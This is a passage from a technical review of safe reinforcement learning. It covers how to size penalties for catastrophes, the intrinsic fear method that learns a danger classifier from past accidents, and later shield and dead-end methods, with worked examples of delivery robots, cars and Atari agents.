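The bound assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, the rewards have known limits, and the designer can recognise every violation. The designer doesn't have to identify irrecoverable states, which Thomas and colleagues point out would require knowledge of the dynamics. But choosing a safe H requires some of the same knowledge, because H is the longest time that can pass between losing control and crashing.

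The assumption that the agent keeps receiving the penalty forever after a crash also matters. If rewards in the same task ranged from −1 to 0 per step instead of from 0 to 1, C would have to exceed 1.11 rather than 0.11. If the episode ended at the crash with these rewards, the agent would get 0 for all the remaining steps, which is better than any negative reward, so crashing early might be the best policy.

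Something like this may have happened in the experiments in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a robot arm had to reach past pillars to a target. At each step, the arm received a penalty equal to its distance from the target plus a constant. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and an arm with no extra penalty for approaching the pillars ended up colliding every time. The experimenters then let the arm pass through the pillars and penalized it 0.2 for each step inside one.

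Thomas and colleagues' guarantee concerns the optimal policy, which the agent can't compute without knowing the dynamics. They extend it to an agent with a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state and the agent judges each action by the worst state in the set, its preferred action is safe wherever some action looks good enough by that standard. They found this too conservative in practice, so their algorithm averages over several models instead, which the theorem doesn't cover. The algorithm estimates r_min and r_max from experience and updates C after every episode, but the designer still has to choose H, which they set to 10. A longer horizon would detect dangers that develop more slowly, but the model's errors build up over longer predictions.

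Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots: a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward. Falling over counted as a violation for all but the cheetah, which instead had to keep its head off the ground. The algorithm matched or beat the returns of several safe methods that learn no model, with a fraction of their violations. When the researchers set the penalty C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower improvement in reward.

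The rival methods needed more tuning. One of them turns a limit on risk into an adjustable penalty. Thomas and colleagues tried settings from 1 to 1,000 for this method, and chose 1,000 for the hopper and the cheetah but 1 for the ant and the humanoid.

Their algorithm also rewards the agent for varying its behaviour, a common aid to exploration called entropy regularisation. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a large enough finite penalty can give the same solutions as a strict safety constraint when there is no such bonus. With the bonus, a finite penalty gives only δ-safety, which allows a small probability of unsafe behaviour. This is because the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α is the weight of the bonus, so no action's probability reaches zero. But the probability of an unsafe action falls quickly as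 its value drops: with two actions, the agent chooses the unsafe one about one time in a million if its value is about 14α below that of the safe one.

### Risks that depend on chance

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, but it doesn't work as written. They call an action p-irrecoverable if it leads to a violation with probability at least p, however well the agent acts afterwards. They assume that such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula requires qγᴴ > p, but they also note that q can't exceed p. With rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty satisfies both conditions.

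Correcting the algebra would not solve this, because in a random environment no bound based on rewards and time alone can be enough. The penalty has to exceed the difference in reward between two actions divided by the difference in their risk. One action's risk can be just above p and the other's just below, and for any penalty, the two risks can be so close that a small difference in reward outweighs the difference in expected penalty.

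Suppose a robot can earn 8 by a safe route, with a 0.0001 probability of catastrophe, or 10 by a shortcut, with a probability of 0.001. It can also stay put, which earns nothing and carries no risk. Ignoring discounting, the safe route beats the shortcut if

8 − 0.0001c > 10 − 0.001c

which means that c must exceed 2/0.0009, or about 2,222. The safe route beats staying put if c is below 8/0.0001 = 80,000.

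The designer can therefore choose any penalty between about 2,222 and 80,000, such as 10,000, and needs only a rough idea of the risks. But if both risks are really ten times lower, the range becomes 22,222 to 800,000, so 10,000 is too small and the robot takes the shortcut. If both are ten times higher, the range becomes 222 to 8,000, so 10,000 is too large and the robot never leaves its dock.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards are. They call it the Minmax penalty. They bound it using two properties of the environment: its diameter D, which reflects how long the agent may take to reach a final state, and its controllability, which reflects how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. Suppose that a riskier policy always raises the probability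 of catastrophe by at least κ. It can gain at most (r_max − r_min)D in task reward, so a penalty above

(r_max − r_min)D/κ

always outweighs the gain. If rewards vary by 1 per step, trips last up to 20 steps, and κ is 0.05, a penalty of 400 is enough. If κ is 0.001, the same formula gives 20,000.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty in a simple chain of states and recorded how often the optimal policy failed and how long the agent took to learn it. Penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and penalties that were too large slowed learning. They found the same pattern in a grid with a pool of lava, where the penalty ranged from 0 to 5. Their agent estimates its own penalty from the values it has learned so far. When its moves were reliable, it learned to take the short path beside the lava. When its moves often went wrong, it settled on a larger penalty and took the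 long way round.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards. To make the comparison fair, they set the limit on expected cost to 0 for rival methods that use one, instead of the usual 25 or so. Agents trained with those methods still collided fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty collided much less but earned less reward.

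These results suggest that an agent can learn a useful penalty without being told the risks in advance. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. An agent that estimates the penalty from experience also has to enter unsafe states while it learns.

### One penalty for two jobs

If a robot has several jobs, there may be no single penalty that produces the desired behaviour on all of them. Suppose the robot with two routes can also run a second errand, which gives a reward of 0.5 and carries an unavoidable 0.001 probability of the same catastrophe. It will accept the errand only if the penalty is below 500, but it will take the safe route on the main job only if the penalty is above 2,222.

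Penalties fail to produce the safe route and the errand together partly because of what the owner wants. That combination earns 8.5, with a total risk of about 0.0011. Taking the shortcut and refusing the errand earns more (10) at a lower risk (0.001). An owner who cares only about total reward and total risk therefore has no reason to want the safe route and the errand together, and a limit on total risk wouldn't produce that combination either.

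The owner might still want both for other reasons. Perhaps the errand delivers medicine and 0.5 understates its value, or the owner wants the robot to do every job in the least dangerous way available, as many safety rules for people require. The designer could achieve this with a separate penalty for each job, but would then have to know each job's rewards and risks.

### Too much caution

A designer who is unsure of the risks might choose an enormous penalty to be safe, but this can make the agent useless in a random environment. The robot with two routes, for example, stays put if the penalty is above 80,000, even though the safe route ends in catastrophe only once in ten thousand trips. In a task without randomness, raising a penalty that is already large enough wouldn't change the best policy.

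The Minmax penalty has this problem by design. If staying put counts as a safe ending, the smallest penalty that minimises the robot's risk is 80,000, and above that the robot never delivers anything. Nangue Tasse and colleagues accept this. They want their agent to solve the task only when doing so doesn't compromise safety. That may be right if the robot could kill someone, but a delivery company wouldn't want it if the robot might only scratch a door.

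Large penalties can also discourage an agent from exploring while it learns. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) observed this with collision penalties in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, and noted that low penalties can lead to reckless movement. They had the agent learn which actions to avoid, so that its safety would depend less on setting the penalty correctly.

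The best penalty weight also varies between tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a safeguard corrects dangerous actions before the agent carries them out, and a penalty teaches the agent to propose fewer of them. For a simulated pendulum, every penalty weight tested led to stable learning. For a quadrotor, only the higher weights reduced the number of corrections. But a low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal. There, the best safe action lies at the edge of what the safeguard allows, so the agent has to go close to danger to do well.

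### Accidents too rare to learn from

Even a penalty of the right size has no effect until the agent has experienced a catastrophe. Suppose the robot with two routes learns by Q-learning with a penalty of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, and chooses at random one time in ten. Once it has learned the reward for each route, it prefers the shortcut, and it makes about a thousand trips on average before its first catastrophe there. The catastrophe lowers the shortcut's estimated value from 10 to about −990, so the robot switches to the safe route.

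But the robot still tries the shortcut at random now and then, usually without trouble, and each success closes a tenth of the gap. After about 60 successes, which take around 1,800 choices, the shortcut looks better again and the robot returns to it. The penalty is well within the right range, but the estimates mostly reflect the last few dozen trips, which almost never include a catastrophe. A much smaller correction size would average over more trips, but the robot would then need tens of thousands of trips to learn the risk.

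In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) make a general argument about the size of the penalty, using the example of a car learning to overtake. The car's return is between −1 and 1 for an ordinary trip and −r for an accident. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the expected return by pr. When pr is negligible, the car may do better by driving recklessly and completing more manoeuvres, so r must be much larger than 1/p to keep the probability of accidents below p. They suggest a target of one accident in a billion trips, which requires a penalty well above a billion.

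A penalty this large makes learning very noisy. The average squared return is at least pr², and subtracting the square of the mean hardly changes it when p is small, so the variance is about pr². With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the variance is 10¹¹ and the standard deviation is about 316,000, whereas the returns from ordinary trips differ by at most 2. Estimating the expected return with a standard error of 0.1 would take ten trillion trips.

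Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy in the direction that seems to raise the average return. This direction is harder to estimate than the average itself. A common remedy is to subtract a typical return, called a baseline, from each result, but they argue that the difficulty remains because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They add that an accident occurs on average once in 1/p trips, so any method that learns from sampled trips needs at least about that many.

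One way to reduce the variance is to learn from better samples. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) separates ordinary events, whose effects on the estimated direction average out to zero, from rare critical ones such as crashes and near misses. Leaving out the ordinary events removes their noise without biasing the estimate. However, with a penalty of 10¹⁰, nearly all the variance comes from crashes, so this helps little unless crashes also become more common in the samples. If a simulator produced a crash in one trip out of ten and the program gave each crash less weight to compensate, the variance would drop from 10¹¹ to about 1,000. But the engineers would have to know how to cause realistic crashes and how much more often they happened in the simulator than on the road.

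Thomas and colleagues' work suggests another reply, which is that the penalty has to be much larger than 1/p only if accidents are unlikely results of actions that usually turn out well. If the agent can predict that an action will end in a crash ten steps later, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough. The agent can also learn about the crash from its model, if the model is accurate and the designers have specified what counts as a crash. For some accidents, such as a tyre bursting, no model can make this kind of prediction.

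Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own solution is to take safety out of the reward. The learned part of their system chooses goals such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which cars to let through. A planner that doesn't learn then finds a path that serves these goals without leaving the road or coming too close to another car's predicted path. They showed the system merging into traffic in a simulator, but used proprietary software and call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The system also depends on good predictions of what other drivers will do, so it avoids a very large penalty but requires expert knowledge that is hard to provide.

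*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) supports this separation theoretically. A safety filter is a program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The paper proves that an agent trained with a perfect filter, which intervenes only when necessary, can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The theorem assumes that somebody has already built such a filter. The paper also notes that tolerating no failures is equivalent to giving them an infinite penalty, which explains why no finite penalty can guarantee zero failures when outcomes are random. In experiments on simulated robots, the filtered agents had no safety violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

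### Choosing the penalty automatically

Researchers still set some penalties by hand, such as the robot arm's penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) enforces safety with a filter based on known dynamics, so it doesn't need a penalty to keep the final policy safe.

*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit limits on the penalties for tasks without noise. Suppose an agent gains α for reaching its goal, loses λ for breaking a safety constraint, and loses |μ| for each unit of fuel or time it uses. The paper's theorem requires λ to be greater than α, so the agent can't get a positive total reward by reaching the goal if it breaks a constraint. It also requires |μ| to be less than α/τ, where τ is the most fuel or time a safe trip can use. Every safe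 trip to the goal then has a positive total reward, so the agent has no reason to stay put.

The designer usually doesn't know τ in advance, so Ni and colleagues estimate it by training the agent on two simpler problems. The agent first learns to reach the goal as fast as possible without the safety constraints, and then with them. Practising without the constraints is reasonable only in a simulator.

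*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies Thomas and colleagues' reasoning to offline learning from recorded experience. The method keeps the estimated values of unsafe actions, and of actions missing from the records, below those of safe actions. How low these values must be depends on the number of steps before the violation and the highest and lowest rewards along the way, so the designer still needs an estimate of H.

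*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the simplest recent proposal. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. Agents trained this way learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks.

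However, the rule would be too lenient for the delivery robot. Its state values all lie between 0 and 10, so the penalty would be at most 10 unless early bad luck pushed some estimate far below its true value. The shortcut would then still be worth at least 8.1, against 7.29 for the corridor, so the robot would keep taking it and falling down the stairs on one trip in twenty. The range of values measures how much the robot could gain or lose on a trip, but the penalty it needs also depends on how often it falls.

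## Intrinsic fear, a penalty learned from past catastrophes

Lipton and colleagues proposed that the agent learn a penalty from its own catastrophes instead of relying on one set by hand. In their method, called intrinsic fear, a second neural network learns to recognise the situations that came shortly before those catastrophes. The agent then loses reward whenever it enters a similar situation. If this works, the designers don't need to know in advance where the dangers are, and the penalty applies only near them.

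### Why a deep Q-network repeats its accidents

Lipton and colleagues built a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem they wanted to solve. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the new height. A player who goes past either end of the hill falls and dies. The player can do well with a simple policy of moving right below some threshold and left above it.

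A DQN quickly finds a nearly optimal threshold but doesn't keep it. As training continues, the network alternates between a sensible threshold and a policy of always going right, and the player keeps falling at a steady rate.

This happens because a neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so training on one state also changes the estimates for others. In a table, each state and action has a separate entry, which changes only when the agent tries that action in that state. While the player falls often, the training data contain many falls, and the network's estimates near the edge stay low. Once the player has learned to keep away, nearly all the data come from the safe part of the hill, where higher is always better. The network can then raise its estimates near the edge too, because few falls remain in the data to keep them low. Eventually the network rates going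 right as the best action everywhere, and the player falls again.

A replay buffer delays the problem only until the buffer fills and starts dropping its oldest experiences. Keeping every experience doesn't solve it, because falls make up a shrinking share of the data as safe steps accumulate. Lipton and colleagues found the same problem with a version of Sarsa, so it isn't limited to Q-learning.

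They also say that agents that store their values in a table never have this problem. A table does prevent forgetting, but it doesn't protect an agent from rare accidents. The robot with two routes went back to its dangerous shortcut because it kept trying the shortcut without having an accident. A network can forget the danger even while the agent stays far away from it.

Later experiments support the explanation, though they show that the problem varies between tasks. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained an agent until its score stopped rising. They then copied its network into a second agent that started every game from the point where the first had got stuck. The two agents had separate weights, so what the second learned could not damage the first's skill at the earlier part of the game. With Rainbow, an improved DQN, this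 raised the score in 75% of the games, with a median gain of 25%. Training a single agent for twice as long gained only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gained 7.4%.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first agent got stuck at 6,600 points, although its replay buffer contained experience from beyond that point. The second agent reached 14,500. When Fedus and colleagues trained a network on one part of this game, its prediction errors rose in all the other parts they examined. In Pong, training on one part usually reduced the errors elsewhere. These experiments did not measure repeated accidents, but *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that a Pong agent's rate of catastrophic actions fell only when its learning rate was set to zero.

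Deep reinforcement learning agents can still forget earlier tasks. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to park a car in one kind of space for 500,000 steps and then switched to another kind. Two of the three algorithms, PPO and Drama, got much worse at the first task after the switch. SAC kept its skill while its million-step replay buffer still contained enough of the old data, but began to forget as new data replaced it.

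### How the agent learns what to fear

Intrinsic fear adds a classifier, the fear model F, to an ordinary DQN. It gives each state a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. Training works as follows:

1. The agent acts as usual and stores its experiences in a replay buffer. A detector reports each catastrophe when it happens.
2. After a catastrophe, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states copied is the fear radius, k. The earlier states of the same episode go into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.
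3. After every step, the program trains the fear model on a small batch of states. Half come from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
4. The program also trains the Q-network, but subtracts a penalty from the usual target. When an action leads to state s′, the new target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If s′ is itself a catastrophe that ends the episode, the target is r − λ. (Lipton and colleagues print the first formula without γ.)

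The fear factor rises steadily from zero to its full value, which matters in tasks where early episodes are very short. In Cart-Pole, a standard balancing task, an untrained agent drops the pole in fewer than 20 steps. With a fear radius of 20, every state it has seen therefore counts as dangerous, and applying the full penalty at this stage made training diverge.

The method helps counter forgetting because the danger buffer keeps the states that preceded old accidents. Half of every batch for the fear model comes from this buffer, even when accidents have become rare. The fear model therefore continues to give high scores near the edge of the hill, which lower the Q-network's targets there. The player can drift towards the edge and turn back without falling again.

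However, training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states means that F is not really a probability of catastrophe. If a state makes up a share d of the danger buffer and a share u of the safe buffer, an ideal classifier gives it the score

F = d / (d + u)

Suppose the delivery robot uses a fear radius of 1. It only ever falls from the landing, so the landing is the only state in the danger buffer. The junction and the earlier states of trips that end in a fall go into the safe buffer. The landing's score is therefore 1, whether the robot falls once in twenty crossings or once in a thousand. Adding states from successful trips to the safe buffer would lower the score only slightly, to 0.89 if the landing were one of eight states on each trip.

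A big advantage of intrinsic fear is that the designer no longer needs to know how often accidents happen. An ordinary penalty had to exceed 28 when the robot fell on one in twenty crossings, and 1,890 when it fell on one in a thousand. With intrinsic fear, λ has to exceed only about 1.2 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, because the robot is penalized on every crossing and not just when it falls.

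But the robot no longer takes this into account either. Suppose a fall is worth −20 to the owner and happens once in a thousand crossings. With λ = 2, the robot goes through the courtyard, which is worth 4.30 from the entrance, although the route by the landing is worth 4.78. It gives up almost half a point to avoid a risk that lowers the owner's expected return by about 0.01. The penalty therefore has a global effect even though it applies to only one state. Like a fixed penalty for stepping onto the landing, it will probably outlast the danger if the owner installs a railing, because the old falls stay in the danger buffer.

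### How much reward the penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues' first theorem limits the damage to the original objective. Let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, weighted by the discount factor if there is one, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let π* be a policy that is optimal for the original reward, and let π̃ be optimal once the fear penalty is included. If π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then

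η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The proof compares the two policies under the changed reward. Here π* loses at most λ in each danger state and nothing elsewhere, so it still earns at least η(π*) − λε. The policy π̃ is the best one under the changed reward, so it earns at least as much as π* does. The penalty can only lower a policy's reward, so π̃ also earns at least η(π*) − λε under the original reward.

In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. If the optimal policy spent 1% of its time in danger states, the theorem would allow a loss of 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1. Above 2.5%, the allowed loss would exceed 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. With the λ of 0.5 that Lipton and colleagues used for Atari games, 1% would allow a loss of only 0.005. Even this can be substantial when points are rare. An agent that scores one point every 50 steps averages 0.02 per step, so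 it could lose a quarter of its score.

The guarantee is strongest when ε is zero, meaning that some optimal policy never enters a danger state. That policy then stays optimal, and the penalty can only affect how the agent learns. Lipton and colleagues consider this condition realistic for many tasks, arguing that a good self-driving car should never be a split second away from killing somebody. They admit that it doesn't hold everywhere, for instance if a pot of gold lies near the edge of a cliff.

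Adventure Seeker is rather like that cliff, because the reward is highest right next to the drop. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. A rough calculation puts the best place to turn back about five moves from the edge, where a little extra height no longer makes up for the risk of a fall. The fear radius was also five, so the danger zone begins at about the same place. A player following the optimal policy might therefore spend something like half its time in danger states, and λε would be about 20. The bound is then useless, but the actual loss is probably small. Staying ten moves further down the hill costs only 0.1 per step. (With much less discounting, a fall costs more, so the optimal policy stays further from the edge and the theorem's assumption is safer.)

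Lipton and colleagues' practical example has the same difficulty. They imagine a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, but going even slightly closer than the closest safe shave would be disastrous. Intrinsic fear could make this robot safer, but we could learn little from the theorem about how much worse its shaves would be.

The theorem also bounds lost reward, not accidents. If the fear model gives every danger state a score of 1, the same inequalities show that π̃ spends no more time in danger states than π* does. But if π* is itself dangerous, the theorem doesn't guarantee that π̃ will be safe, which depends on whether λ is large enough.

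### What happens when the fear model is wrong

The first theorem assumes a perfect fear model, and a real one makes mistakes. Lipton and colleagues' second theorem compares an agent that learns with an imperfect fear model to one that learns with a perfect one. Suppose the imperfect model is the classifier that best fits N sampled states, out of some set of possible classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in value is at most a constant times

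λ (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the set of classifiers, the largest number of states that they can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the classifiers are. The loss grows in proportion to the fear factor and shrinks as the agent collects more examples.

The full theorem also allows the agent to plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one. Errors in the fear model then do less damage because they don't spread back as far, but the agent becomes more short-sighted. This is worthwhile only when the expression above is greater than 1, which means the fear model is very unreliable.

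The bound is conservative. If VC is 100 and λ is 40, the agent would need about 4,000 examples before the bound dropped below 1, even if the constant were only 1. Half of these would be danger states, and each fall supplies five, so the agent would need about 400 falls. In the experiment, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts.

A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the fear model is tested on the same distribution of states that it learned from. As an agent learns, its policy changes, and so do the states it visits. A fear model that is accurate on the states it was trained on may be wrong about the states the agent visits later. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues therefore add a term that grows with λ and with the change in the distribution of states from one update to the next. The term disappears if the policy converges, but they designed the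 method for agents whose policies keep oscillating, and for those agents the term may be large.

Old data can also make the agent too cautious. The danger buffer collects states from all of training, including those visited by earlier, much less skilled policies. A state five moves from a crash may be dangerous early in training but manageable for a skilled agent, which is still penalized for entering it.

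### The experiments

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on five tasks. They averaged the results over five training runs for Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, and over three for Seaquest. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. In the Atari games, each lost life counted as a catastrophe.

| Task | Fear radius | Fear factor | Result with intrinsic fear |
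|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40, reached after 1,000 moves | No falls after the first 14 attempts |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | Phased in over a million steps | Far fewer failures than the ordinary DQN |
| Seaquest | 5 | 0.5 | Higher score, similar rate of lost lives |
| Asteroids | 5 | 0.5 | Higher score |
| Freeway | 5 | 0.5 | Rapid progress where the ordinary DQN scored nothing |

The Cart-Pole results depended heavily on the fear radius. Lipton and colleagues first tried a radius shorter than 20, and some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical DQN, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a danger score above one half for exactly the last five moves before each failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned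 the agent earlier. With a radius of 20, the same state could enter the danger buffer after one episode and the safe buffer after another, so the scores rose more gradually.

Later work on dead ends explains why a short radius fails. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies the same kind of state that Thomas and colleagues call irrecoverable. A penalty inside a dead end can't help an agent already there. It can still affect earlier choices by spreading backwards through the Q-values, but the agent then relies on the same network that tends to forget. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the idea to treating patients, and points out that the states next to a dead end may offer the last chance to act. A fear radius has to be long enough to include those states.

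In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player scores by shooting fish and dies by colliding with one or running out of oxygen. Agents with intrinsic fear seemed to lose fewer lives early on. Later they played in a way that scored more points but lost more lives, and overall they lost lives at a similar rate to the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent was trading lives for points.

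The size of the penalty makes this plausible. With a fear factor of 0.5 and a radius of 5, a death reduces the agent's reward by at most about 3 points, 2.5 for the five danger states and 0.5 for the death itself. Atari experiments usually rescale rewards so that any gain counts as 1. On that scale, an agent should accept a death that lets it shoot four more fish. The penalty was too small to rule out dying, so the fear model could have been working perfectly.

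The Freeway result is evidence that intrinsic fear also speeds up learning, but not that it prevents disasters. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. An agent exploring at random almost never gets there, so the ordinary DQN scored nothing in the first few thousand episodes and had nothing to learn from. The fear penalty gave the agent some feedback on every attempt. Freeway also fits the first theorem poorly, because the chicken can hardly cross the road without coming within a few moves of a car.

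Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of training the Q-network more often on stored catastrophes, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports a related attempt with an agent that still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. The experimenters saved the starting position of each failed episode and sometimes started new episodes from there. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward didn't improve. Both results suggest that repeating the accidents isn't enough, and that marking the states before them may matter more.

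### What designers still have to know

The designers need a detector that recognises a catastrophe after it has happened, but they don't have to know the dynamics of the environment or which policies lead to catastrophes. For a car, Lipton and colleagues suggest an impact sensor. The requirement is fairly easy to meet when the damage is immediate and obvious, but harder when it appears later. If a delivery robot loosens a handrail and somebody falls the next day, no sensor on the robot will connect the two events.

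Setting the fear radius also requires knowledge. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge this but say the knowledge is easy to obtain and express, because it is a single number. The radius resembles the horizon H that Thomas and colleagues' method requires, since both depend on how long a disaster takes to develop. In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues found the right value by watching agents fail and examining the fear model's output. This does no harm in a simulator, but with a real machine each wrong guess could cause more crashes.

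The right value of λ still depends on the rewards, and Lipton and colleagues give no general rule for setting it.

The designers also have to believe that good policies can avoid danger states. Lipton and colleagues say their method suits problems where disasters are preceded by recognisable danger, as when a car gets close to a pedestrian. They expect it to fail if a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state, because the fear model couldn't distinguish the last few states before the catastrophe from all the others.

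Even with all this knowledge, the agent must have accidents before it can learn to avoid them. In Cart-Pole, the pole can fall to the left or the right, and the cart can run off either side. A fear model trained only on falling poles has no examples of the cart running off the track. Fourteen falls or a few hundred dropped poles don't matter in a simulation, but a car maker could not accept as many crashes on the road. Intrinsic fear therefore helps an agent avoid repeating catastrophes but offers very little protection against the first one.

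### Later methods that learn from accidents

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, criticise methods that have to visit dangerous states, because doing so may damage a robot. They teach their agent from a few examples instead. They warn that an agent that remembers only a single image of a danger may avoid everything that resembles it. A self-driving car, for example, would be useless if it kept away from other vehicles instead of learning to drive safely among them.

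Other researchers accept that the first accident will happen and try to learn more from it. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg and Stone (2022) record each catastrophic combination of state and action in a database. They use it to build a shield, a program that blocks the agent from repeating the mistake. Several agents can share one database, so each is protected from repeating the others' mistakes. In a range of settings, the method did better than an ordinary learning algorithm and several earlier safety methods. Past catastrophes also stay on record, and because the shield blocks actions without changing the reward, there is no penalty size to choose.

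In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and colleagues also leave the task reward alone. In addition to the usual value estimates, their agent learns a second set, without discounting, in which a bad ending counts as −1 and everything else as 0. An action that is certain to lead to a dead end has a value of −1. These values limit how often the agent may choose each action while exploring. The cap is 1 plus the action's value, so the agent never chooses an action that is certain to end badly, and it can choose a harmless one as often as it likes. Unlike the fear model's scores, these values reflect how likely a bad ending is. The agent still has to learn them from bad endings, and the cap can't protect it until it has.

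In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) cite intrinsic fear as a forerunner of their method, MICE. They study agents that must keep a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit, and they found that these agents consistently underestimate future costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate will expect a cost of 9.5 on average. Such errors make dangerous states look safer than they are.

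To correct this, MICE stores unsafe states in a memory and adds a cost when the agent enters a similar state. The added cost depends on how close the new state is to the ten most similar ones in memory. In four navigation tasks and four simulated running tasks, MICE considerably reduced violations and earned about as much reward as rival methods, or more. Gao and colleagues also replaced the learned cost with fixed amounts of 3, 5 and 15. The agents then earned less reward, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a cost of 3. So the improvement came from adding the cost in the right places rather than raising it everywhere.

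MICE differs from intrinsic fear in how long the penalty lasts. Lipton and colleagues increase λ to its full value and leave it there. Gao and colleagues reduce the weight of the extra cost as training goes on, so that the agent's estimates can approach the true costs. This avoids a permanent change to the objective. But the memory holds unsafe states from the most recent version of the policy, so it will contain few old accidents once the agent has behaved well for a while. Gao and colleagues keep each new policy close to the last one, which should make sudden relapses less likely. They don't test whether old mistakes eventually return, the problem intrinsic fear was meant to solve. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes a table of values and infinitely many visits to every state, including the unsafe ones.

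*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a fear signal with a penalty for violations. The signal rises when the system predicts danger or its predictions are very uncertain. The car may enter a situation that raises the signal if there is good reason to, but the average signal has to stay within a limit. That seems sensible, because a car that refused every such situation would never join a motorway. The size of the penalty comes from an argument like Thomas and colleagues'.

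Gao and colleagues concede that for a real car, the cost of collecting unsafe states is "prohibitively high". They suggest filling the memory from existing records instead. The agent would then start with some knowledge of the dangers, but only if those records included enough accidents in situations similar to those the car will face.

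## What safety methods ask an expert to know in advance

Safety methods based on expert knowledge differ greatly in how much of it they require. One might need only an impact sensor on a car's bumper, which a car maker can easily buy, while another might need a complete list of the safe ways to drive, which nobody has. Lipton and colleagues' criticism that such methods may presume too much expert knowledge therefore doesn't apply equally to all of them.

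We can compare safety methods by what someone has to know, who has to know it, and when. A person walking beside the delivery robot only has to notice that it is heading for the stairwell, while an engineer who writes rules before the robot's first trip has to anticipate that it might.

| What somebody must know | Who or what supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|
| That a catastrophe has happened | A sensor | Afterwards |
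| That a catastrophe is about to happen | A person watching, or a trained classifier | Just before the action |
| How the next action will change a measured quantity | A model fitted to earlier data | Before training |
| One safe policy, however slow | An existing controller or a human operator | Before training, and on call during it |
| How the environment can behave, and an exact rule for what counts as safe | Engineers | Before training |
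| Which policies are safe | Engineers, or a computation from a detailed model | Before training |

The rows are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, although the order varies between tasks. For example, describing how a water tank fills is easier than building a controller that keeps a helicopter in the air.

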